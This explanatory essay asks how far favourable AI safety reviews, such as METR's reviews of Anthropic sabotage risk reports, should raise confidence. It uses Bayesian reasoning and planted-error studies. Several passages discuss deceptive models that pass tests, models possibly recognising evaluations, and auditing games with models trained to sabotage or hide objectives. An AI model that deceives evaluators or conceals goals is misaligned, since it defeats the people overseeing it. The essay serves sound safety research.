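# How much a favourable safety review should raise confidence that an AI system is safe

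## What is a safety review, and what does a favourable verdict claim?

A safety review of an artificial intelligence system critically examines a claim that the system is safe enough, along with the evidence for it, and ends in a judgement. The claim normally comes from the developer, the company that builds the system. Since 2025 some developers of the most capable ("frontier") systems have published such claims at length, alongside reviews by their own staff or by outsiders. Several of the outside reviewers have agreed with the developer. How much this agreement should reassure anyone depends on exactly what the reviewers agreed to, which is less obvious than it sounds, and on how often reviewers miss problems, who they are and what the developer let them see.

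In a typical case from October 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a report on the danger that its models might act on aims nobody intended them to have. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) made the safety claim that the risk of such actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed the report from inside the company (an internal review). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed it from outside the company (an external review). METR agreed with the claim but objected to parts of the argument. Agreement with a safety claim, with or without reservations, is a favourable verdict.

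### The argument under review

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an argument, made claim by claim and backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which people will use it. Energy, petrochemical and transport firms used to show safety by following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave firms little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole, and safety cases emerged as the alternative. The developer writes the safety case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and then it goes to the decision-maker, such as a board or a regulator.

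Buhl and colleagues break a safety case into four components and sketch each one for an imaginary AI model:

- The scope states which system the case covers and how people will use it. In the sketch, anyone with a free account can reach the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff.
- The objective states what "safe enough" means. Theirs is a probability below one in ten million per year that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths.
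- The arguments connect the evidence to the objective, for instance by claiming that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried.
- The evidence includes test results, expert consultations and reports from outsiders who attacked the system.

A system counts as unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. The developer must explain why following its safety framework, the company-wide policy for testing and restricting its models, keeps the risk acceptable, as well as show that it followed the framework. A reviewer who confirms only compliance has therefore established much less than that the system is safe.

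Buhl and colleagues cite complaints that safety cases create false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write or review well. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

Anthropic's pilot report comes close to this form. It traces nine routes to catastrophe, from backdoors in code to the sabotage of decisions inside governments. It then makes three general claims about Claude Opus 4: that the model was unreliable on long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to hold stable dangerous goals. The main practical advantage of writing the argument down is that a reviewer can challenge each claim separately.

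### Testing, critique and assessment from scratch

People use "third-party assessment" for at least three different activities, and a press release will not always make clear which of them took place.

Testing means running the model and recording what it does. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024 by the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), describes the usual methods. Testers put large sets of questions to the model, or give it tools and a multi-step task such as finding a hidden "flag" in a target computer. Specialists also probe it by hand. In the most expensive studies, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. The results describe the model under particular conditions, and somebody still has to work out what they imply about the risk.

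In a critique, the reviewer asks whether the developer's own argument holds up. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes an example. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download, OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate the worst a malicious user could do with it. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat this, so OpenAI asked external assessors to examine its methods and results instead. OpenAI changed the procedure in response to their comments, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave its reasons for declining the others.

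An independent assessment from scratch is a bigger job, because the outsider draws up its own list of dangers, decides what evidence would bear on them, and reaches its own estimate. METR says its 2025 review of Anthropic was not an assessment of this kind. Anthropic set out the evidence and arguments, and METR criticised them. In what METR calls a holistic assessment, METR would build the case for risk or safety itself, perhaps considering different threats. The difference matters because a critic who works through the developer's list of dangers can easily overlook one that is not on it.

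Buck, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, similarly separates generating facts from analysing evidence, and producing an assessment from reviewing someone else's. Under his classification, METR's review of the sabotage report analyses evidence to review someone else's assessment, while tests for dangerous capabilities generate facts. Public scorecards such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also analyse evidence, but they produce original assessments. He suspects that outsiders will generate only a small part of the most important facts and that the developer will report the rest. If so, even a very good external reviewer will mostly be reasoning about facts from the company under review.

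OpenAI lists three kinds of external work: independent evaluations, methodology reviews, and sessions in which subject experts try out the model and score its usefulness. Under the division above, the evaluations and expert sessions are testing, and the methodology reviews are critique. The list does not include an outside assessment of the whole risk.

### Why a favourable verdict is not a certificate

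A certificate would go further than any of this by giving confident assurance that a particular system is safe. On 24 October 2024 the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, wrote that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to give that assurance, though they could provide a "snapshot" of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. Two open problems in the same post help explain this caution. The institute could not claim that its testers were getting close to the most that a well-motivated user could get from a model, and it did not know how far quick automated tests could replace slow, expensive ones. On 13 November 2024 it said that its tests were not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorsed the safety of a particular model.

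Two years later the institute's role looks much the same. Eastern Eye's 2026 article *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* says the institute neither approves nor bans models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, would like it to do more to build up a British assurance industry, but they note that this would exceed its remit as a security research body and that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. They also propose a certification scheme, but the UK's accreditation service would run it, and it would certify the firms that evaluate AI, not the models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a certification process in October 2026, according to a consultant's commentary, *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026), but this is still a proposal.

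It is harder to say whether the science has matured. When the UK government presented the institute's trends report in December 2025, it said that safeguards were improving but that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way. Brinsa also reports a disagreement from October 2026 over why newer Anthropic models attacked outside software projects less often in replayed tests than an earlier model had. Anthropic doubted that the drop was due to the models' awareness of being tested, while the institute was unsure whether the models had become better behaved or better at recognising tests. An evaluator who cannot tell which of these happened cannot certify that a model is safe, so the 2024 judgement probably still holds.

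### What the reviewer agreed to

In its summary, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that "catastrophic sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is low". Shortening this to "METR found Claude safe" would be wrong in several ways.

The verdict covers two named models, plus any others that fall within limits Anthropic set out in its report. A later and more capable model may well fall outside them. The verdict covers sabotage by the model itself, but not other risks, such as whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. It is less clear which uses the verdict covers. Anthropic's claim includes both internal and external use, and METR's summary has no restriction, but a later sentence in the review mentions only "internal usage" of Opus 4. This looks more like loose drafting than a deliberate narrowing, but readers have to compare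 passages to find out whether the verdict extends to paying customers.

A verdict also depends on when the review takes place. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, it again agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Nobody deciding whether to release the model could have had that evidence. A verdict on present risk is also weak evidence of whether the developer is ready for more dangerous systems. Buck treats preparedness as a separate question, and warns that current risks will probably look inconsequential until shortly before they become severe.

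METR can "agree" with a claim even when it finds problems with the developer's case for it. It grades each major claim separately on whether the developer supplied adequate information, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR believes the claim. For the main claim about Opus 4, METR recorded significant issues with both the information and the reasoning, but agreed with the claim because it judged that the issues did not affect the conclusion.

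In a more extreme case from May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it, and said it would likely have disagreed based on that evidence alone. Evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests, persuaded it. Such agreement provides some reassurance about the model, but it does not endorse the developer's analysis and so is not a reason to trust the developer's next report.

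### Two meanings of "independent"

Writers on AI safety call reviewers independent in two senses, often without distinguishing them. Reviewers are statistically independent if their errors do not tend to occur together, so that when one overlooks a flaw, the others are no more likely than usual to overlook it. The other sense concerns motive. A financially independent reviewer has no income, job or assets that depend on the developer, and so lacks one obvious reason to prefer a particular verdict.

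Neither property guarantees the other. Two professors with no stake in a company may make the same mistake because they read the same misleading test results. Two employees who both want the product to ship may still make unrelated mistakes if they use different methods and data. In the 2025 exercise, METR's staff did not work for Anthropic, but Anthropic gave them a draft of its internal review along with the report, so METR's review was not blind to Anthropic's.

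OpenAI invokes both senses when it describes its external assessors. It says they protect against blind spots, which they can do only if their errors differ from its own. On motive, it says that it offers to pay all of them, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. It also reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

### From words to probabilities

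Most verdicts on catastrophic risk are expressed in words rather than numbers. METR calls the sabotage risk from Opus 4 "low" in the summary of its 2025 review, without giving a number there, and "very low" later in the review. If a developer takes "very low" to mean one chance in 100,000 and a reviewer takes it to mean one in 1,000, they can agree on the wording while their estimates differ by a factor of 100. The objective that Buhl and colleagues sketched, which specifies an event, a threshold and a period, would at least reveal the disagreement, though it is hard to see what evidence could confirm a figure as small as one in ten million.

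The risk that a safety claim describes is also different from the probability that the claim is true. METR thought that Opus 4 might be doing misaligned reasoning that the evaluations would not reveal. This slightly lowered METR's confidence in its conclusion but did not change the conclusion. Readers of a review need to know how much to change their estimate of the probability that the claim is true, and a medical test illustrates the calculation.

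Suppose that 20% of patients with a certain cough have an infection. Before any test, a doctor should give such a patient an 80% probability of being free of it. This is the prior. The odds are the ratio of the two probabilities, 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. Now suppose that the test comes back negative for 90% of uninfected patients, but also for 30% of infected ones. A negative result is then three times as probable without the infection as with it, and this 3 is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

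posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 4 × 3 = 12 to 1

The probability that the patient is uninfected, called the posterior, is 12/13, or about 92%. Counting people gives the same result, because among 1,000 such patients, 720 uninfected and 60 infected people test negative. The probability of infection has dropped from 20% to about 8%.

In a safety review, a favourable verdict corresponds to a negative test result, and "safe" means that the safety claim is true. The 30% of infected patients who test negative correspond to the false-pass rate, the probability that a review is favourable when the system is unsafe. The 10% of uninfected patients who test positive correspond to the false-alarm rate, the probability that a review is unfavourable when the system is safe.

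## How far should one favourable verdict move a probability?

The doctor's calculation carries over to safety reviews with new labels. For a favourable verdict, Bayes' rule becomes:

odds of safe to unsafe after the verdict = odds before × (1 − false-alarm rate) ÷ false-pass rate

The last two terms make up the likelihood ratio, which safety engineers already use. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) use its logarithm, which they call Good's measure, to judge how well a piece of evidence distinguishes a claim from its denial.

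Suppose a reader thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being unsafe before any review. A safe system always passes, and the reviewer passes an unsafe one 40% of the time. Out of 1,000 such systems, 900 safe ones and 40 unsafe ones would pass, so a favourable verdict lowers the probability that the model is unsafe to 40 in 940, or about 4.3%. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5, so the verdict raises the odds that the model is safe from 9:1 to 22.5:1.

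The verdict has removed more than half of the risk, but a reader who hears that the experts agreed and treats the matter as settled has gone much too far. The result also depends heavily on the reviewer:

| False-pass rate | Probability unsafe after a favourable verdict, no false alarms | The same, with a 20% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 40% | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 8.2% | 10% |

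The right-hand column describes a stricter or more erratic reviewer, who also rejects a fifth of the safe systems. For the reviewer in the running example, this raises the final figure from 4.3% to 5.3%. Adding the same 20 points to the false-pass rate instead would raise it to 6.3%. The contrast is much greater for the best reviewer in the table, where 20 points of false alarms move the result from 0.6% to 0.7% and 20 points of false passes move it to 2.7%. This is because the calculation subtracts the false-alarm rate from one and divides the result by the false-pass rate, so adding to a small false-pass rate has a large effect. Whenever a review is informative at all, an extra point of false passes raises the final figure more than an extra point of false alarms.

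The reviewer in the bottom right corner passes 80% of unsafe systems and 80% of safe ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a favourable verdict leaves the reader's probability unchanged at 10%.

False alarms matter much more when the verdict is unfavourable. If safe systems always pass, a single rejection proves that the system is unsafe. In the running example, a rejection raises the probability that the system is unsafe from 10% to about 57% if the false-alarm rate is 5%, but only to 25% if the rate is 20%. A rejection from a reviewer who rejects every system would leave the probability at 10%.

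The size of the change also depends on the starting probability. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the system is unsafe should lower that to about 29% after the same favourable verdict. Someone who starts at 1% should go to 0.4%. They agree completely about the reviewer, and the verdict multiplies both people's odds that the system is safe by 2.5. One review cannot settle an argument between people who start with very different views of AI risk, because they will still be far apart afterwards.

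### Verdicts that everyone expected

In the running example, the reader should expect a favourable verdict with 94% probability before the review begins, which limits how much reassurance that verdict can provide. The reader's present estimate must equal the average of the two estimates they might hold afterwards, weighted by the probability of each verdict. Otherwise, the reader could predict which way their estimate would move and should have moved it already. Here, a 94% chance of ending at 4.3% and a 6% chance of ending at 100% average out to the original 10%.

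Now suppose the reader is 99% sure the verdict will be favourable. At most one of the original ten percentage points can belong to cases where the reviewer objects. At least nine remain in the 99% of cases where the reviewer approves, so a favourable verdict cannot lower the probability that the system is unsafe below about 9.1%, however eminent the reviewer is. But an unfavourable verdict could move the estimate most of the way to certainty that the system is unsafe.

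This limit applies to percentage points, and a change of a few percentage points can still be proportionally large. If the reader starts with a 1% probability that the system is unsafe, there is a 99% chance that even a perfect reviewer will pass it, yet that verdict lowers the reader's probability from 1% to zero. When the danger is a catastrophe, removing that last percentage point may be worth a great deal. An expected verdict can therefore still be useful. People may have expected it because the system was probably safe or because the reviewer hardly ever objects to anything, and the review was a waste of time only in the second case. To tell these cases apart, a reader has to ask what the reviewer would have done with an unsafe system.

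A similar rule applies to a second piece of evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) adopts a formula from Bloomfield and Rushby in which the second item adds most when it would be surprising given the first item alone, but unsurprising if the claim is also true. A second report that repeats the first one's test results would usually add little, because those results are already expected.

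### Would the document have looked the same?

The pseudonymous writer on AI nostalgebraist asked a version of this question about the system card for Anthropic's Claude 4 models, the document in which Anthropic describes the models and the tests it ran on them. If the model were deceptive, nostalgebraist asked, wouldn't Anthropic have observed the same things? And wouldn't a company that had released a deceptive model, mistakenly believing its checks were good enough, have published much the same card?

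If the answer to both questions is yes, the likelihood ratio is 1, and 120 pages of results should not change the reader's estimate of the probability of deception. Length and technical detail do not help unless some of the detail would have been different for a deceptive model.

One reason for suspicion was that Anthropic ran its tests on many versions of the model during training, and the results influenced what it did next. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes a fixed set of tests, the final version will pass even if it is unsafe. The tests' false-pass rate then approaches 100%, however good they were at the start.

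Anthropic staff who worked on the assessment disputed this account. They said they had not trained the model against a fixed set of alignment tests in this way. They also said that, because they had examined earlier versions too, a deceptive model would very likely have slipped up at some point. They added that the alignment assessment was never a safety case. They considered the release safe because they believed the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.

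The point about slips implies that the false-pass rate is well below 100%, which seems plausible for a clumsy deceiver but much less so for a skilled one. Suppose, for illustration, that the 10% in the running example consists of an 8% chance of a clumsy deceiver, which passes the tests a fifth of the time, and a 2% chance of a skilled one, which always passes. After a clean set of results, the total probability of deception falls to about 3.8%, but the probability of a skilled deceiver rises slightly, from 2% to 2.1%, because the results make a clumsy one less likely. The results therefore justify more confidence that the system is not deceptive, but they give no reassurance about the skilled deceiver, which is the more dangerous case.

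The argument from lack of ability can deal with that remainder, since it gives a separate reason to think 2% was too high. But the argument weakens as models become more capable. The October 2026 disagreement between Anthropic and the AI Security Institute over replayed tests raised nostalgebraist's question about an actual result.

### Why nobody should believe "one in a million"

Some safety claims include a very small number, like the one in ten million per year in the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a reader cannot simply adopt such a figure. A risk calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe if the argument behind the calculation is sound. Experts are fallible, so the reader also has to consider the possibility that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound,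 then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its argument has a serious flaw, in which case the true risk is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the reported figure and brings the total to about 11 in a million. If the experts refined their calculation and lowered the reported risk to one in a billion, the total would only fall to about 10 in a million, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the chance that they are wrong.

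In Ord and colleagues' example, the reported risk of catastrophe is one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the estimate rises to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported risk.

Ord and colleagues think one in a thousand is an optimistic guess for the chance of a flaw. They cite a statistical model of biomedical publishing which suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. They also cite hospital studies which imply that 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dose error, even though lives depend on the arithmetic.

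"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in an argument into errors of calculation, model and theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin's nineteenth-century estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was an error of theory, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. A reviewer who repeats the sums will catch errors of calculation but may well miss the other two kinds. In a safety case for AI, wrongly assuming that a system behaves the same way under test as in use would be an error of model or theory.

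Before the RHIC, an American particle collider, began operating, physicists reviewing its safety calculated that the chance of its producing a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. Their argument took around 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being unsound, over a million times the calculated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though all observers would find that their own planet had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the calculation and found an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year.

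Some claimed figures are smaller still. *Probing the Improbable* also discusses the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, whose safety Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano analysed. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano later spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is anywhere near that reliable, so such a number mostly reflects how unlikely disaster would be if the argument had no flaws.

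Extra uncertainty could lower a claimed risk of 40% as easily as raise it. But a claimed risk of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so practically any error of consequence pushes the estimate up. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid acts like dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that dropping one won't end the world. With no plausible mechanism for disaster, not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and readers should take reported figures at face value, the one in a billion would still become about one in ten million.

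The hardest quantity to estimate is the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it, and in their example it matters exactly as much as the chance of a flaw. An argument can also fail while its conclusion still stands, as happened in the RHIC episode and in METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic.

In the formula, a favourable verdict mainly reduces the chance that the argument is flawed. Suppose a report claims a risk of one in a million, the reader thinks there is a 10% chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk given a flaw is one in a thousand. Before the review, the reader's overall estimate should be about 1 in 10,000. If the reviewer overlooks a flaw 40% of the time, a favourable verdict lowers the estimate to about 1 in 23,000. A much better reviewer, who overlooks only 5% of flaws, would lower it to about 1 in 150,000.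 To make the risk from a hidden flaw as small as the risk in the report, the reviewer would have to miss fewer than one flaw in 110, and the total risk would still be about two in a million.

Ord and colleagues recommend adding separate lines of argument, so that one still holds if another fails. Giddings and Mangano did this in their analysis. They argued that any black holes from the collider would decay, and that any that did not would keep an electric charge and so behave like those that cosmic rays create harmlessly. They also argued that even neutral, stable black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or be of a kind that would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

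### Are the numbers invented?

Nobody has measured the 10% or the 40% in the running example for any AI system, and some safety engineers think people should not put numbers on this kind of confidence at all. Graydon and Holloway (2016), who worked at NASA, examined twelve methods for doing so in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. In a typical method, an analyst scores each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the scores into a figure for the main safety claim. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the inventors' own examples where they could and then altered them slightly. Nine of the twelve methods gave an implausible answer in at least one case.

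One safety argument covered 21 hazards, and the evidence on one of them was strongly unfavourable. The score for the whole system fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, because the favourable evidence on the other hazards outweighed it. When Graydon and Holloway merged 19 of the hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence about it, the score fell to 0.08. In another case, they reduced the analyst's confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, and confidence in safety fell only from 90% to 86%. An analyst who is almost sure that the list is incomplete should be far less than 86% confident that the system is safe.

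The evidence for the methods was thin. The inventors of one had tested it on 31 master's students, but apparently used the same data to tune and assess it. The inventors of another had asked 21 safety experts for their opinion after a presentation. None of the methods had a trustworthy source for its input figures. Graydon and Holloway put the burden of proof on those who want to use these methods to approve critical systems, though they do not say that probability theory is wrong. They answer the objection that there is no alternative by arguing that an untested number may be worse than an untested judgement in words, because readers are likely to trust the number more.

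The counterexamples mostly don't apply to the running example, because applying Bayes' rule to a single verdict involves no hazards to merge and no chain of scores to combine. The complaint about inputs does apply in full. If the 40% is a guess, so is the 4.3%, which is given to one decimal place only so that readers can check the arithmetic.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends rough numbers by comparing AI with the Challenger space shuttle disaster, where the engineers who warned of danger also had no large statistical trials to draw on. When doing nothing is one of the options, a decision-maker has to work with experts' imprecise and contested probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby draw a more mixed lesson from Challenger, where managers relied on numerical estimates that understated their uncertainty. They point out that words can mislead too, as when officials' different interpretations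 of "fair chance" contributed to the failure of the Bay of Pigs invasion. Readers could likewise interpret METR's verdicts of "low" and "very low" in different ways.

A sensible compromise is to use the calculation conditionally. If the false-pass rate is 40%, a favourable verdict leaves almost half of the original risk, and a reader can accept this without believing that the rate is 40%. Someone who refuses to choose a number but relies on the verdict to release a model is still acting as if the rate were low.

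### An attempt to put numbers on AI safety cases

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate the probability that the main claim of an AI safety case is true. The claim was that deploying a model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk.

Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby in which reviewers first check the logic of the case, then look for objections, called defeaters, and only then estimate probabilities. To estimate probabilities for individual claims and defeaters, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own.

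The "experts" in this poll were 50 copies of one language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each assigned one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The polling ended after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points. Copies that gave steadier answers were given more weight. The researchers tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all about events after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities matched the outcomes better than the human forecasts did.

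The panel then considered eight defeaters from a published template for a cyber safety case. It gave seven of them a probability between 62% and 73%, including the objection that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down. It gave 19% to the eighth, the objection that a model might scheme its way around fine-tuning. Ten repeated runs gave similar answers.

This is weaker support than it looks. Repeatable answers can still be wrong, and as Graydon and Holloway remark, a method that always reported medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable. Fifty copies of one model are also far from fifty separate opinions. The narrow band of answers may mean only that the model assigns a probability of about two-thirds to most plausible-sounding objections. Success on public forecasting questions, which eventually have clear answers, is weak evidence of how well the panel can judge a company's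 behaviour in an emergency.

Barrett and colleagues combined their estimates for a small fragment of the safety case, which had seven elements that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the fragment, they needed about 99.3% confidence in every element. With illustrative figures between 60% and 90% for the elements, multiplying the probabilities gave about 17% for the fragment, and a more cautious formula gave zero. A full safety case would have many more elements, and 95% confidence might not be nearly enough for a dangerous system.

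They acknowledge that the calculation treats the claims as independent, although the same team and budget may be behind several of them, and that it penalises thoroughness, because every extra uncertain claim lowers the total. They conclude that the figures are useful for comparing versions of an argument and finding weak points, but not as absolute levels of confidence. They also cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

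In December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending both of these formulas for general use. Their new method takes account of how the claims are related. For example, having both testing and code analysis can raise confidence if they address the same worry in different ways. They also reply to Graydon and Holloway that most of the counterexamples come from applying formulas to bad arguments. Under Assurance 2.0, reviewers would reject a case with one badly supported hazard, or with a hazard list that nobody trusts, before doing any calculations.

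That deals with the counterexamples, but only if the reviewers notice the bad argument. If they wrongly pass it, the calculation goes ahead anyway, and the resulting figure is based on the assumption that the review was right. A reader who wants to know how far to trust the review still needs a false-pass rate.

### Using ranges

A range represents ignorance more accurately than a single figure, and it is often enough for a decision. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the cautious formula is a Fréchet bound, the lowest possible probability that several claims are all true when nobody knows how they are related. If seven claims each have 95% confidence, the probability that all of them are true is between 65% and 95%. The zero in Barrett and colleagues' example is also a lower bound, so it does not mean that the fragment was certainly false.

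Suppose that, in the running example, a reader's prior for "unsafe" lies between 5% and 20%, the false-pass rate between 20% and 70%, and the false-alarm rate between zero and 20%. After a favourable verdict, the most reassuring combination leaves a 1% probability that the system is unsafe, and the least reassuring leaves 18%. That range is wide, but a reader who requires a risk below 0.1% does not need to narrow it, because even the lowest value is about ten times too high.

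Such a demand is not unusual for systems that could do great harm. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) stress in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that critical systems need confidence orders of magnitude higher than everyday systems do, and that everyday methods do not scale up to provide it. For example, an aircraft may be required to be so safe that a failure is not expected even once in the combined lifetimes of all aircraft of that type.

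A reader can also work backwards from the confidence they need. To lower the probability that a system is unsafe from 10% to 1%, the odds of safety must rise from 9 to 1 to 99 to 1, which takes a likelihood ratio of 11. If safe systems always pass, the reviewer must catch at least ten out of every eleven unsafe ones. To lower the probability to one in a thousand, the reviewer could miss at most one in 111. Studies of how often real reviewers miss planted or known flaws give some idea of whether either standard is realistic.

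## How often do reviewers miss a flaw that is there?

Ordinary reviews do not reveal a reviewer's false-pass rate, because the flaws the reviewer missed mostly stay hidden. To estimate it, researchers plant flaws and count how many the reviewers find. Medical editors tested their referees this way in the 1990s, and AI researchers now test auditors with models they have deliberately corrupted. The referee experiments correspond roughly to the part of a safety review that critiques a written argument, and the audit experiments to the part that tests the system itself.

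### Planted errors in medical papers

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, had accepted, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to that number. One of the five groups thought it was doing an ordinary review and did no better or worse than the rest, so the result probably isn't due to reviewers taking less care because they knew it was a study.

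Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) described a larger trial at the same journal in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* The 607 reviewers were due to receive three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Some dropped out, and between 418 and 522 examined each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on peer review. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

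Two of the three groups were trained after reviewing the first paper, either in a full-day workshop or with a package to work through at home. An earlier report on the trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), shows that the trained groups found about three major errors in the second paper, against 2.1 for the untrained group. This advantage had disappeared six months later. About 81% of the workshop participants had expected their reviews to improve, so reviewers' confidence seems a poor indicator of how many errors they catch.

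Richard Smith, who edited the *BMJ* at the time, wrote in *Peer review* (Smith, 2006) that no reviewer in these experiments found all the errors, some found none, and most found about a quarter. He also thought peer review unreliable for detecting fraud, because reviewers take the authors' data on trust. The *BMJ* asked for raw data once or twice and found that checking it was difficult, expensive and slow.

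Reviewers also score poorly when the errors have not been planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of genuine reports of randomised trials, in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the deficiencies in reporting.

### Missing an error is different from passing the paper

These reviewers missed between two-thirds and three-quarters of the planted errors, but that is not their false-pass rate, because a reviewer who misses six of nine errors can still reject the paper for the other three.

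The 2004 report is more useful to a reader of safety reviews because it also records what the reviewers recommended. Schroter and colleagues thought the doctored papers were poor enough that reviewers should have recommended rejection. On the first paper, 70% of the reviewers who stayed in the trial did so, as did 58% of those who later dropped out. On the second paper, 76% of the untrained group recommended rejection, compared with 84% of those who had attended the workshop and 92% of those who had received the package. Depending on the group and the paper, between 8% and 42% of reviewers failed to reject a paper they should have rejected. This range somewhat overstates how often reviewers passed a bad paper, because it includes those who asked for major revisions, which few people would call a favourable verdict.

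The verdicts were much better than the error counts partly because each paper contained nine errors, so the reviewer had many chances to notice one. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing each error, independently of the others. The reviewer would then miss all nine with probability 0.7⁹, or about 4%. If the paper had only one error, the same reviewer would miss it 70% of the time.

An AI system may well be unsafe because of a single flaw, such as a dangerous tendency that appears only in unusual circumstances. The verdicts on papers with nine serious errors overstate how likely reviewers are to catch a single flaw. The error counts are probably a better guide, though they may understate what referees can find, because some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper.

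In the 2008 analysis, favourable reviews came disproportionately from the reviewers who had noticed the least. The error that reviewers found most often was a biased method of assigning participants to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had spotted this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not.

### Blind audits of AI models

In the AI version of these experiments, often called an auditing game, researchers train a model to have an unwanted behaviour, then give it to auditors who do not know what the behaviour is. The results vary widely, and much of the variation seems to depend on how well the researchers hid the flaw.

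Flaws are easiest to find in a model that makes no effort to hide them. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested the methods Anthropic uses to audit models before release, in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They used three models trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it, and two harmless models. A human working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. But the test was very small, and an auditor who missed half of all such saboteurs would still catch three out of three one time in eight.

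Flaws are harder to find when a model conceals them. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model on invented documents about biases in its reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. The model learned to exploit these biases, and the researchers also trained it not to reveal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective. All four were looking at the same flaw in the same model, so the result does not establish a 25% miss rate for audits in general. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) covers more flaws, and reports that an AI agent uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours without human help.

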